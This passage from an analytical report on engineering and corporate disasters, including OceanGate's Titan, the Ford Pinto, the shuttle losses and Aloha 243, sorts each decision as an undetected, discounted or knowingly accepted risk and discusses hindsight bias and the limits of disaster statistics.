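On this evidence, Ford discounted the risk. Its managers knew the tank was weak and chose to save money, but nobody has shown that they expected the Pinto to be much more dangerous than its competitors. Someone who thinks a failed crash test is enough to show a serious danger could fairly say that Ford knowingly accepted the risk.

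### Titan's first hull

On 18 June 2023 the submersible *Titan* imploded on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, which built and operated *Titan*. Two passengers had paid $250,000 each for the dive, and a third had paid $150,000.

OceanGate built two hulls for *Titan*, both mainly of carbon fibre. The best-known warnings were about the first, which never went to the *Titanic*. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, gave Rush a report on pieces cut from the ends of that hull. Lochridge had found "very visible signs" that the layers were separating and that the material was porous, according to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). Rush recorded a meeting with him on 19 January, at which he said that "there has to be some confidence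 in senior management", according to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the lack of a timely investigation a missed opportunity to intervene.

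That March, more than 20 people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could have catastrophic results. They wanted him to follow the rules of a classification society, an independent body that checks a vessel's design and construction. The professional society whose members drafted the letter never formally sent it, but Rush got a copy and phoned the person who had started it. Rush told one of the signatories that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable".

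OceanGate later argued on its website that classification was not enough to make a dive safe, because classification did not check how operators behaved. That is true, and it is a reason to check operators as well as the hull. Every other crewed submersible known to be able to reach the *Titanic* had been reviewed by a classification society or met a military standard.

In December 2018 Rush dived alone to 3,939 metres in the first hull. The following April he took three people to 3,760 metres, and they heard cracking noises. One of them, who owned a submarine, wrote to Rush afterwards that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down, and asked what result would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data, and gave no stopping point in the reply that the Coast Guard quotes.

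In May 2019 a pilot found a crack in the hull, and the director of engineering refused to approve a dive to the *Titanic*. He said Rush wanted to grind out the crack, repair the hull and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate told customers that the expedition was off because the support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. It fired the director of engineering in July, but scrapped the hull after more pressure tests.

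### The bang on dive 80

For the second hull, OceanGate changed the material and built two models at one-third scale. One imploded at 2,800 metres, short of the *Titanic*'s depth of 3,840 metres, and the company stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail. OceanGate then changed the manufacturing method to reduce wrinkles in the carbon fibre, but did not build a model using the new method. The full-sized hull passed a pressure test equivalent to a depth of 4,200 metres and reached the *Titanic* 13 times in 2021 and 2022.

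Those dives were weaker evidence of safety than they might seem. If each dive had carried a 21 percent risk of implosion, *Titan* would have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving all 13. The risk was probably not constant either, since a hull can weaken with use, and OceanGate had never tested how many dives this one could take.

Rush relied instead on sensors to detect the sound of cracking and gauges to measure how much the hull deformed. On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* came up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. The gauges recorded a sudden jump. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". *Titan* made three more dives that month, two of them to the *Titanic*.

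OceanGate's staff plotted the strain on the hull against time, which made it hard to compare dives. When NTSB investigators plotted the same data against depth, they saw that parts of the hull had behaved differently near the surface since the bang, probably because layers of carbon fibre had separated. They concluded that OceanGate did not know the hull was damaged.

The U.S. Coast Guard's investigators were less forgiving. They pointed out that the hull had become much noisier between the 2021 and 2022 expeditions, and that someone without much engineering expertise could see this in the dive log. Rush had often said that new noise from a hull that had gone quiet would give ample warning of danger.

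The two findings are compatible. OceanGate had the evidence but discounted the risk. Its staff misread the strain data, and Rush did not treat the noise as the warning he had said it would be. The company never ran the tests that would have shown how long the hull would last, so that risk is closer to undetected.

OceanGate then left *Titan* outdoors for much of a Canadian winter and towed it behind a ship the next summer, which may have damaged it further. The company was short of money, and Rush was lending it his own. In 2019 the director of engineering helped stop an expedition, but nobody held that job during the 2023 expedition.

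### Does risking your own life show disbelief?

That Rush was on board is good evidence that he did not expect *Titan* to implode that day. Someone who knowingly sells a deadly product would avoid using it himself. Rush had also made the deep test dive by himself in 2018, before taking passengers to that depth. The Transocean and BP staff who accepted the pressure test on *Deepwater Horizon* likewise stayed on the rig.

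Rush's willingness to dive in *Titan* himself doesn't prove that he thought the danger was small. Mountaineers and test pilots take risks they believe are serious, and Rush had invested his money, time and reputation in the submersible. He might have accepted a 1 in 100 chance of dying for the sake of the company. If he believed the risk was that high and took customers anyway, he accepted it on their behalf, and sharing the risk did not reduce it for them.

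Stockton Rush's statements about *Titan*'s safety matter more here than his decision to ride in it. The Coast Guard found that he exaggerated its safety margins and the number of test dives on the final hull. People also exaggerate about products they trust, so this doesn't show whether he believed *Titan* was unsafe, but it does mean that his passengers could not judge the risk for themselves.

Most likely, Rush accepted more danger than most people would and badly underestimated how much there was. He thought the industry's rules were unnecessary and ran a poor engineering programme, so he fits the other two explanations for rule-breaking better than the amoral calculator. He had removed people who might have corrected him. The law sometimes treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but under the sorting rule his case counts as a discounted risk.

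### Where knowing acceptance is most plausible

Johns-Manville differed from Ford and OceanGate in more than its managers' characters.

| | Asbestosis at Johns-Manville | The Pinto's fuel tank | *Titan*'s hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm appeared | Years or decades after exposure | Immediately, in a crash | Immediately |
| Who suffered it | Workers | Customers and their passengers | Rush and his passengers |
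| How easily victims could trace it | With difficulty, if nobody told them they were ill | Fairly easily | Very easily |
| Commercial pressure | Fear of lawsuits and lost sales | Competition from other small cars | Shortage of money |

A delay before harm appears matters most to a manager who expects to have left by then. It also helps a company hide the cause, because a worker who falls ill after twenty years may have had several employers. An implosion gives a submersible's operator neither advantage, and Rush could not have profited from a hull that he expected to fail with him inside it.

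It is also easier to knowingly accept a risk when the victims are outside the group that makes the decision. The Browns did not work in the asbestos dust. But distance from the danger isn't enough to make people knowingly accept a risk, since NASA's managers were not on the shuttle either, and most of them seem to have expected it to come back.

Competition adds a different argument, that restraint won't save anybody. A carmaker that spends more on fuel tanks may lose customers to a rival whose tanks are as dangerous as its own used to be. Its managers can then fully believe in the danger and still think that restraint would only hurt their own company. A rule binding every manufacturer removes that excuse, but Ford's memo was part of an effort to argue against such a rule.

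All these conditions also make it easier to disbelieve a danger, as Merck's managers seem to have done. Investigators can therefore use them to decide where to look for knowing acceptance, but to prove it they still need evidence like Smith's report on the X-rays.

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of asbestos claims, more than thirty years after Smith advised the company not to tell sick men what was wrong with them.

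## Where the three-way sorting breaks down

Sorting the nine disasters by hazard, decider and date gives 21 verdicts.

| Hazard | Decider | Date | Evidence held | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: nerve damage | Grünenthal | 1959–61 | Complaints from doctors and pharmacists | Discounted |
| Thalidomide: birth defects | Grünenthal | Up to 15 November 1961 | None known | Undetected |
| Thalidomide: birth defects | Grünenthal | 15–27 November 1961 | Lenz's warning | Discounted |
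| Vioxx: heart attacks | Merck | May 1999 | A biological theory, no trial result | Undetected |
| Vioxx: heart attacks | Merck | 2000–04 | VIGOR, then the Alzheimer's trials | Discounted |
| *Challenger*: weak joint | NASA and Thiokol | Before the 1977 test | None | Undetected |
| *Challenger*: weak joint | Managers at Marshall and Thiokol | 1977–86 | Test results and burned seals | Discounted |
| *Challenger*: cold seals | NASA's top officials | 27–28 January 1986 | Thiokol's objection, which never reached them | Discounted |
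| *Columbia*: foam strikes | Shuttle managers | 1981–2002 | Damage on flight after flight | Discounted |
| *Columbia*: weak carbon panels | Shuttle managers | Before January 2003 | No tests with large pieces of foam | Undetected |
| *Columbia*: damaged wing | Ham and other senior managers | January 2003 | Film of the strike, engineers' doubts | Discounted |
| *Deepwater Horizon*: unstable cement | Halliburton | February–April 2010 | Three failed tests | Discounted |
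| *Deepwater Horizon*: unstable cement | BP | March–April 2010 | One bad result, apparently unread | Discounted |
| *Deepwater Horizon*: leaking well | BP and Transocean staff on the rig | 20 April 2010 | A failed pressure reading | Discounted |
| *Deepwater Horizon*: buckling pipe | BP and Transocean | Before the blowout | None | Undetected |
| 737 MAX: MCAS | Boeing | Up to March 2019 | A simulator result, engineers' questions | Discounted |
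| 737 MAX: MCAS | FAA | December 2018–March 2019 | An estimate of 15 crashes | Discounted |
| Asbestos: asbestosis | Johns-Manville | From the 1940s | Diagnoses of its own workers | Accepted |
| Pinto: fuel tank | Ford | From 1970 | Failed crash tests | Discounted |
| *Titan*: damaged hull | OceanGate | July 2022–June 2023 | A bang, strain readings, more noise | Discounted |
| *Titan*: hull's lifespan | OceanGate | 2021–23 | No tests of repeated dives | Undetected |

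Fourteen of these verdicts are discounted risk, six are undetected and one is accepted. Labelling each disaster by its gravest verdict gives eight discounted, one accepted and none undetected, even though six of the nine disasters involved an undetected hazard. Including more deciders would change the totals again, since Distillers and Merrell each made their own decisions about thalidomide. Counting decisions is the most useful of these methods because a remedy has to change a decision, but the total still depends on how finely we divide them.

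### Knowledge spread across an organisation

A company's employees can together know every part of a warning without any of them seeing the danger. American law can still treat the company as knowing about it. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew, so the bank could "know" something that none of them did. This makes it easier to punish a company, but it doesn't explain the company's decision, because nobody acted on the combined knowledge.

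The sorting rule depends on what a named decision-maker knew, and it counts a warning that never reached that person as a transmission failure. That works for *Challenger*, where one phone call about the O-rings might have led the launch director to stop. It works less well for the 737 MAX before the first crash, because the warning signs were scattered across Boeing and each looked manageable alone. One more memo to the chief project engineer might have achieved little, because somebody had to work out what the facts meant together. Boeing could have done that by repeating its failure analysis after the redesign. The risk still counts as discounted, because the company had the facts, but better reporting would have been only part of the remedy.

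Sorting disasters by what the decision-maker knew also favours managers who avoid hearing bad news. One answer is to treat how they run the reporting system as a separate decision. A manager who learns that engineers are afraid to write to him and does nothing about it has discounted a risk, even if he never hears of a particular fault.

### Verdicts that go out of date

Dating each verdict deals with most changes in what people knew, but evidence often builds up gradually. The flood defences that a tsunami overwhelmed at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 had matched the best seismology available when engineers designed them (Downer 2019, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*). By 2011 the science had arguably moved on, and Downer concedes that this weakens the case for calling the accident unforeseeable. The risk was undetected when the plant was built and perhaps discounted by the time the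 tsunami struck, but scientists contested the new findings, so no single date marks the change.

A verdict can also change without new evidence. A manager may accept a serious risk at first, then come to think it is small after several years without an accident. A range of dates is more accurate in such cases, with a separate verdict on the last decision that could have prevented the harm.

### Deciding not to find out

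Suppose the head of product in the electric bicycle example suspects that wet batteries catch fire and cancels the wet-weather test so that no report will exist. The firm then has no evidence, so the risk counts as undetected by definition, which is plainly wrong.

The law has categories for people who should have known about a risk, or who deliberately avoided learning about it. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines negligence and recklessness. People are negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but were not, and reckless if they consciously disregarded it. Both also require a gross departure from reasonable conduct, whereas negligence in an ordinary civil lawsuit requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

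In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The law treats them much as if they had known.

| Legal category | State of mind | Nearest kind of risk |
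|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Unaware of a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed | Undetected or discounted |
| Recklessness | Aware of a serious danger and disregarded it | Accepted, and some discounted |
| Wilful blindness | Suspected the danger and avoided confirming it | Undetected on paper, but closer to accepted |

Knowingly accepting a risk only loosely matches the legal idea of recklessness, because recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 1 in 10 chance of killing the patient has accepted a serious risk, but she isn't reckless if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to the operation.

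For the bicycle firm, the sorting rule's question about remedies works better than its definitions. A test would have exposed the danger, but ordering it was up to the head of product. The remedy is to give somebody else the power to order it, so wilful blindness belongs with accepted risk.

None of the 21 verdicts clearly changes as a result. Nothing in the record shows that Grünenthal's managers suspected birth defects before Lenz called. Merck comes closer to deliberately avoiding the truth, because its head of research thought Vioxx was causing heart attacks and the company then decided against a study of heart safety. But a company set on avoiding the truth would also have had good reason to stop a placebo trial that could expose the danger. Merck kept that trial running, and it eventually exposed the danger.

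### A risk of 1 in 1,000

The definitions treat belief in a danger as all-or-nothing, but in practice people think a danger is more or less likely. Suppose the director of a cable-car company keeps the service running even though she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cable will snap this season, killing the 50 people in the car.

A single decision can both discount a risk and knowingly accept it. Suppose a manager puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, when a fair reading of the inspection reports puts it at 1 in 20. She has discounted the risk, because she has underestimated it by a factor of fifty. But if she knows the national safety limit is 1 in 100,000, she has also accepted a risk that even by her own estimate is a hundred times the limit.

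Choosing between them also requires knowing the risk at which she would have closed the service. If that was 1 in 100, she would have closed it had she believed the inspectors, so the risk was discounted. If it was 1 in 10, she would have kept it open even if she had believed them. Only a regulator or a different incentive would have stopped her, and the sorting rule counts the risk as accepted, although she never believed the inspectors' figure. If the reports had supported her own estimate and the cable was weaker than anyone could tell from them, the risk would have been undetected.

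People rarely write down the level of risk at which they would stop. One of *Titan*'s passengers asked Stockton Rush what result would make him stop, and apparently got no answer. The FAA's decision before the second MAX crash is also hard to classify, because nobody has said what estimated risk would have led the agency to ground the aircraft.

### How hindsight changes the verdict

Anyone who sorts these cases already knows how they ended. The classic evidence on how that knowledge affects judgement comes from psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper.

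Fischhoff gave students about 150 words on a war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. He told another group, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won. They put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4 percent on average, compared with 21.3 percent among students told no result. In all 24 such comparisons, which used four different stories, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

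Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave a relevance rating of 5.78 out of 7 to the fact that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had heard no result gave it 4.28. An investigator who knows which part failed may overrate an old memo about it in the same way.

Telling students to answer as if they did not know the result hardly helped, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the result, and the gain was 8.7 points. This task is close to what accident investigators do when they ask what managers should have seen.

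The groups in the first experiment had only about 20 students each, and attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists a success in 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and failures in 2024 and 2025. Many experiments with other designs have also found hindsight bias. The bias is probably real, but its size in an accident inquiry is uncertain.

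Even a modest hindsight bias can lead an investigator to classify an undetected risk as a discounted one. Suppose a company's files fairly supported a 10 percent chance of failure, and its managers would have stopped at 15 percent, so they had no reason to stop. If hindsight doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, the chance looks like 18 percent, and the investigator will conclude that the managers ignored a clear warning.

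Warnings made before an accident give some protection against hindsight bias. Roger Boisjoly warned of deaths six months before *Challenger*, and members of the submersible industry warned OceanGate by letter five years before *Titan* imploded. People can still overestimate how convincing those warnings looked at the time. Investigators should therefore also look for warnings about parts that never failed. A worried memo about a joint is much weaker evidence if the same engineers wrote two hundred equally worried memos about other parts.

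### Can a hazard be impossible to detect?

Some sociologists think certain accidents give no usable warning. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". In a complex system many parts interact in unexpected ways, and in a tightly coupled one a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Any one combination of small faults may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year. But if a billion independent combinations could each cause a disaster, the chance that at least one happens that year is 63 percent.

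Perrow's main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where individually ordinary faults combined in an unexpected way. As Downer retells it, moisture from a blocked filter tripped some valves, the backup valves were shut, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed. Then a relief valve stuck, and another light gave a false reading.

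Even this example is doubtful. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also misread what was happening. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in writing, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. At least part of the accident was therefore a failure to pass on a known risk. Perrow thought such accidents were rare, and did not count *Challenger*, Bhopal or Chernobyl among them.

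Downer's "epistemic accident" happens when a reasonable belief turns out to be false, and it doesn't require a coincidence. Downer argues that no test reproduces everything about the real world, so engineers have to judge which features matter, and any check on that judgement relies on further assumptions. One of his examples is a genetically modified bacterium that killed wheat plants within two weeks in ordinary soil. The US Environmental Protection Agency's early tests had used sterile soil, which could not reveal the problem. Scientists disputed some of the lead researcher's wider claims about the danger, but the example supports Downer's premise about tests. It also shows that a different test can detect a hazard that the standard one misses.

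Downer then argues that before a failure, a false engineering belief may be indistinguishable from a true one. If some accidents result from such beliefs, even a perfectly run organisation will have some accidents. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how many accidents are of this type, and he accepts that most may not be. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, the Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988.

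### Aloha 243 against the official findings

When Boeing designed the 737, it had good reason to think that cracks would grow slowly and that the skin would tear safely. Its engineers pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they planned for, without producing major cracks. They also drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open harmlessly, as intended. But they had not tested badly glued panels that had spent years in salty air. At that stage the hazard was undetected, and Downer's account fits well.

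It fits the next eighteen years much less well. Overlapping panels on early 737s were joined with a glue that was difficult to apply properly. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the accident, airlines first reported corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing stopped making them this way in 1972. From 1974 there were reports that the tear straps, meant to stop a crack from spreading, were also coming unstuck. That year Boeing told airlines to inspect the joints for fatigue cracks, although none had yet appeared in service.

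The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the FAA shows that people had learned much more before the accident. Aloha itself reported the first fatigue crack in an unstuck joint in 1984. In October 1987, six months before the accident, a Boeing test on a rear fuselage section produced cracks at many points, the same type of damage that later tore the roof off. Boeing had already advised airlines to inspect all joints of this type.

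The FAA made the inspection compulsory for only one pair of joints, partly because its statistics suggested that these were the most likely to crack and partly because a full inspection was so much work. Aloha inspected only that pair, and a different joint failed. The airline had once found a 7.5-inch crack in that other joint on another of its 737s. Boeing had examined Aloha's fleet in November 1987 and found it in poor structural condition, but told only Aloha, not the FAA's inspector. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but did not tell the crew.

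The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* lists the maintenance programme's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause. Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that warnings stand out only once people know what to look for. He has some support from the FAA's account, in which the industry knew about the joints' problems but didn't fully understand their implications. Nobody seems to have realised that many tiny cracks could suddenly join into one too long for the straps to stop.

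But nobody needed to understand that to prevent the accident. The known cracks were reason enough to inspect every joint, and the NTSB thought a mandatory full inspection might have made the accident less likely. So the risk of sudden tearing was undetected, but the FAA and Aloha discounted the risk of cracks in the joints they did not inspect.

Downer wrote in 2010 that the industry had learned from Aloha and nothing like it had happened since. On 1 April 2011 a Southwest Airlines 737 lost cabin pressure in flight, and the airline then found fatigue cracks in five others. According to AIN's *NTSB Sheds More Light on Southwest Scare* (2011), Boeing's chief executive said early findings pointed to poor workmanship, not the design. If so, the Southwest failure was not a second epistemic accident, but it suggests airlines still could not be sure of finding cracked joints in time.

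The buckled pipe at BP's Macondo well is a stronger candidate for an epistemic accident. More testing can reduce the number of hazards like this but not eliminate them. Downer (2017) notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that regulators commonly want critical airliner parts to run for an average of a billion hours before they fail. Demonstrating this with a single test system would take more than 114,000 years.

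Engineers get around the problem by duplicating parts. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But this calculation is wrong if the parts share a weakness, as *Challenger*'s two O-rings did, because the same movement of the metal could unseat both. Downer argues that airliners became reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and learned from decades of service, including many crashes. The makers of a radically new technology don't have that experience.

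### Choosing a remedy when the label is in doubt

People who disagree about which category a disaster belongs in can often agree on a remedy. Mandatory inspection of every joint could have prevented the Aloha accident, whether or not anyone understood how the cracks would join. The sorting is therefore more useful for asking what would have stopped a particular decision than for labelling a whole disaster.

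Sometimes the remedy does depend on which category a risk belongs in, and the evidence is too weak to determine the category. If FAA officials discounted the danger of a second MAX crash, a better estimate would have led them to ground the aircraft, but if they knowingly accepted it, someone outside the agency had to intervene. An outsider with the power to stop flights could have helped in either case, but only with independent evidence, which NASA's safety office lacked about the foam. Independent testing is expensive, and an outsider with a veto will sometimes block a safe product. Both measures are easiest to justify where a single wrong decision could kill many people.

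## How common each kind is, and what the counts can show

Fourteen of the 21 verdicts are discounted risk, but this is poor evidence of how often managers discount a danger. Several of the nine disasters are famous partly because somebody gave a warning and nobody acted on it. Nine disasters is also a very small sample. If a researcher picked six disasters at random and found that managers had discounted the risk in five of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share among all disasters would run from about 36 percent to 99.6 percent.

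Only one of the nine disasters, asbestos, counts as a knowingly accepted risk. Even if the nine were a random sample, the true share of such disasters could be anywhere from 0.3 to 48 percent.

Researchers have collected much larger samples of chemical accidents, building failures and withdrawn drugs. None of them used the three categories, so their figures must be reinterpreted somewhat to fit.

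### How often the danger was new to everybody

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers 167 serious accidents in which a chemical reaction ran out of control at an American site between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. The Board's staff found the accidents by searching more than 40 databases, journals and other sources. In over 90 percent of the accidents, publicly available literature already described the hazard.

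This doesn't mean nine in ten firms ignored a danger they knew about. In June 1999 a truck driver brought a load of sodium hydrosulfide to a leather company in Michigan. The night supervisor had only received "pickle acid" on his shift before, so he sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals produced hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. A chemist could have predicted the reaction, but the supervisor didn't know which chemical had arrived.

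Firms could also miss a hazard by checking the wrong source. Nearly 60 percent of the accidents involved chemicals that the standard American fire-safety ratings either left out or marked as no special hazard. Those ratings describe how stable a chemical is by itself and mostly do not cover what happens when it mixes with another. Better reference works existed, but the companies the Board surveyed did not generally use them.

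A hazard that a firm misses in this way usually counts as undetected there, but it is much easier to find than a hazard new to science, because somebody only has to look it up.

The Board had information about causes for 37 of the accidents. The table lists the causes most relevant to what firms knew, with a rough translation into the terms used in this report. One accident could have several causes.

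| Cause | Accidents, out of 37 | Nearest kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew of the hazard before | 1 | Undetected by anyone |
| The firm failed to identify the hazard | 9 | Mostly undetected at the firm |
| The firm failed to evaluate the hazard properly | 16 | Mostly discounted |
| The firm failed to communicate the hazard internally | 5 | Transmission failure |

The problem in the second row occurred at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia, where three people died in March 2001 as workers tried to open a waste tank. Plastic had hardened around the inside of the tank and blocked the vents, while the hot core kept breaking down and giving off gas. BP Amoco did not know its plastic could do this, because it had not looked carefully enough for such hazards when it developed the process.

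Concept Sciences, a company in Pennsylvania, had the problem in the third row. It knew hydroxylamine was hazardous but did not properly evaluate the danger or design its process around it. Hydroxylamine can explode at a concentration of about 85 percent, and the last reading from the company's tank was 86 percent. The explosion in February 1999 killed five people, one of whom worked for a neighbouring business.

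Building failures suggest a similar pattern. Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, studied 800 cases of damage to structures. Insurance companies supplied the cases, according to Terwel, Boot and Nelisse in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*. Of the cases in which engineers were at fault, an engineering blog, the OH CR4P! Blog, attributes 36 percent to insufficient knowledge, 14 percent to ignorance, carelessness and negligence, and only 7 percent to an "objectively unknown situation". A blog is a weak source, but these numbers fit the Board's finding that firms are often ignorant of things that others in their field know.

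### How often somebody accepted the risk

None of the 13 causes on the Board's list describes a manager who understood the danger and went ahead, so its study could not have found knowing acceptance, however common it was. Turner's study could not have found it either, because of how he defined a disaster. Matousek and Schneider did include a category for acceptance. For 723 of their cases, they recorded how people had dealt with whatever later started the damage, such as an unusually heavy load.

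| How people had dealt with it | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Did not consider it | 26 percent |
| Considered it incorrectly | 26 percent |
| Considered it, but not enough | 16 percent |
| Considered it and accepted the risk | 22 percent |
| Unknown | 10 percent |

The 22 percent is much higher than the one verdict in 21 here, but most of the cases behind it were not disasters. About half cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs. Of the cases that affected load-bearing structures, more than a third involved defects such as cracks and sagging rather than sudden failure. A builder may sensibly accept some chance of a cracked wall because repairing it costs less than preventing it. The 22 percent therefore doesn't show that one in five deadly collapses follows from a knowingly accepted risk.

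Managers think the motive for such gambles is common. For *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes* (2023), Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues interviewed 100 managers at 65 companies that run power stations, oil fields, mines and similar sites. Asked why leaders don't want to hear about problems, 58 said that fixing them costs money when owners have set strict financial and production targets, and 27 said that leaders prefer not to know about a risk so that nobody can hold them responsible. The second answer describes something close to wilful blindness, which belongs with accepted risk. But the managers were giving their opinion of leaders in general, and nobody counted how often leaders had actually avoided finding out about a risk.

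### How long warnings go unheeded

Drugs offer the best data on delay, because doctors publish reports of side effects and regulators record when a drug leaves the market. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked up the first published report of the side effect that led to each withdrawal. The first country typically withdrew the drug six years after that report, and in a quarter of cases the gap was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median gap was three years, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from zero to eight years. Merck withdrew Vioxx four and a half years after the VIGOR result, which was slower than usual but not exceptional.

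Some of this delay was reasonable. In 71 percent of the withdrawals, the best evidence beforehand came from case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one or a few patients. A patient whose liver fails after taking a new drug may have been ill already, and a regulator who waits for more cases has not necessarily discounted the danger. Regulators also disagreed with one another, since only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were each withdrawn in just one country.

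The figures can also be wrong in the other direction, because they start with the first published report. Grünenthal had received letters from doctors about nerve damage well before medical journals reported it.

The choice of starting point makes a large difference. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a median of about one year between the first report "pointing to withdrawal" and the withdrawal itself. That figure comes from a different sample, but a report strong enough to justify withdrawal usually appears later than the first sign of a problem.

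Onakpoya and colleagues also found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner the first report appeared, which they attribute mainly to better monitoring. But part of this trend arises because the study's search stopped in 2014. A drug launched in 2005 had only about nine years to be withdrawn and enter the sample, while one launched in 1955 had almost sixty. A recent drug with a hazard that takes thirty years to appear would still be on sale and missing from the data.

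### Samples chosen for their ignored warnings

Some collections of disasters contain ignored warnings because the researchers looked for them. Dmitry Chernov, who studies risk at ETH Zurich, wrote his doctoral thesis on 45 disasters and five continuing risks. *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (2015) identifies more than 30 recurring obstacles to passing on information about danger. Chernov and three colleagues later examined 20 disasters, including Chernobyl and *Deepwater Horizon*, in which employees had held back warnings or managers had ignored them, and ranked the causes by how often each appeared.

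Studying disasters is a good way to learn why warnings get lost, but it can't show how often they do, because the cases were chosen for having ended badly. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. Similarly, interviews with a divorce lawyer's clients might explain a lot about why marriages fail, but they couldn't show how many do.

Ranking causes by how often they appear in disasters can mislead. Suppose short-term goals featured in 90 percent of such disasters and fear of blame in 70 percent. Those percentages wouldn't show that either one makes a disaster more likely, because most large companies set short-term goals, and many employees fear blame at companies that have never had a disaster. To find out, a researcher would also have to study companies where nothing went wrong.

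Dutch building failures show how much the choice of source can change the answer. Terwel and colleagues compared three collections totalling 741 cases over more than 20 years.

| Source | Cases | Cases with no damage | Main cause in the design phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A construction newspaper | 401 | Under 10 percent | 15 percent |
| Arbitration rulings | 151 | Under 10 percent | 26 percent |
| Confidential voluntary reports | 189 | 84 percent | 61 percent |

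The newspaper cases point mainly to problems on building sites, while the voluntary reports point mainly to problems in the drawings. All three collections are also tiny. The Dutch building industry makes an estimated 20,000 mistakes a year, so the 741 cases are about 0.2 percent of the total.

### The missing denominator

Ignored warnings look very different to an investigator than to the manager who received them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 engineering projects, somebody raises a serious warning about 300, and 10 end in disaster.

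| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 291 | 300 |
| No warning | 1 | 699 | 700 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Projects with a warning were 21 times as likely to end in disaster as the others (3 percent against 0.14 percent). A manager would therefore be wrong to ignore warnings, but 97 percent of them came to nothing, so the manager could conclude from experience that engineers worry too much. An investigator who studies only the 10 disasters finds that 90 percent of them had a warning and may well conclude that managers are reckless, without seeing how many warnings came to nothing.

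Now suppose the engineers had instead raised warnings about 900 of the projects, including the same nine that ended in disaster. One percent of the projects with a warning would end in disaster, and so would 1 percent of those without. The warnings would not help predict disasters, but the investigator would still find that 90 percent of the disasters had been preceded by a warning.

The investigator can't tell these two possibilities apart without knowing how many projects had a warning and ended safely. Almost nobody collects that number, because inquiries rarely follow a successful launch.

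Onakpoya and colleagues estimate that less than 2 percent of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* puts the share at about 5 to 7 percent among drugs that had a safety alert. An alert seems to be a real sign of trouble, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different countries and periods.

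An alert about a drug can be correct even when it calls for something much milder than a ban. More than nine in ten drugs with an alert stayed on sale, but about a third of the Spanish alerts led to restrictions on how doctors could use the drug, and regulators often changed the official product information.

### False alarms and disasters that never happened

Acting on a false alarm can delay a useful product or waste money. In a review published in 2013, the European Environment Agency examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. One of the four was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the public against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

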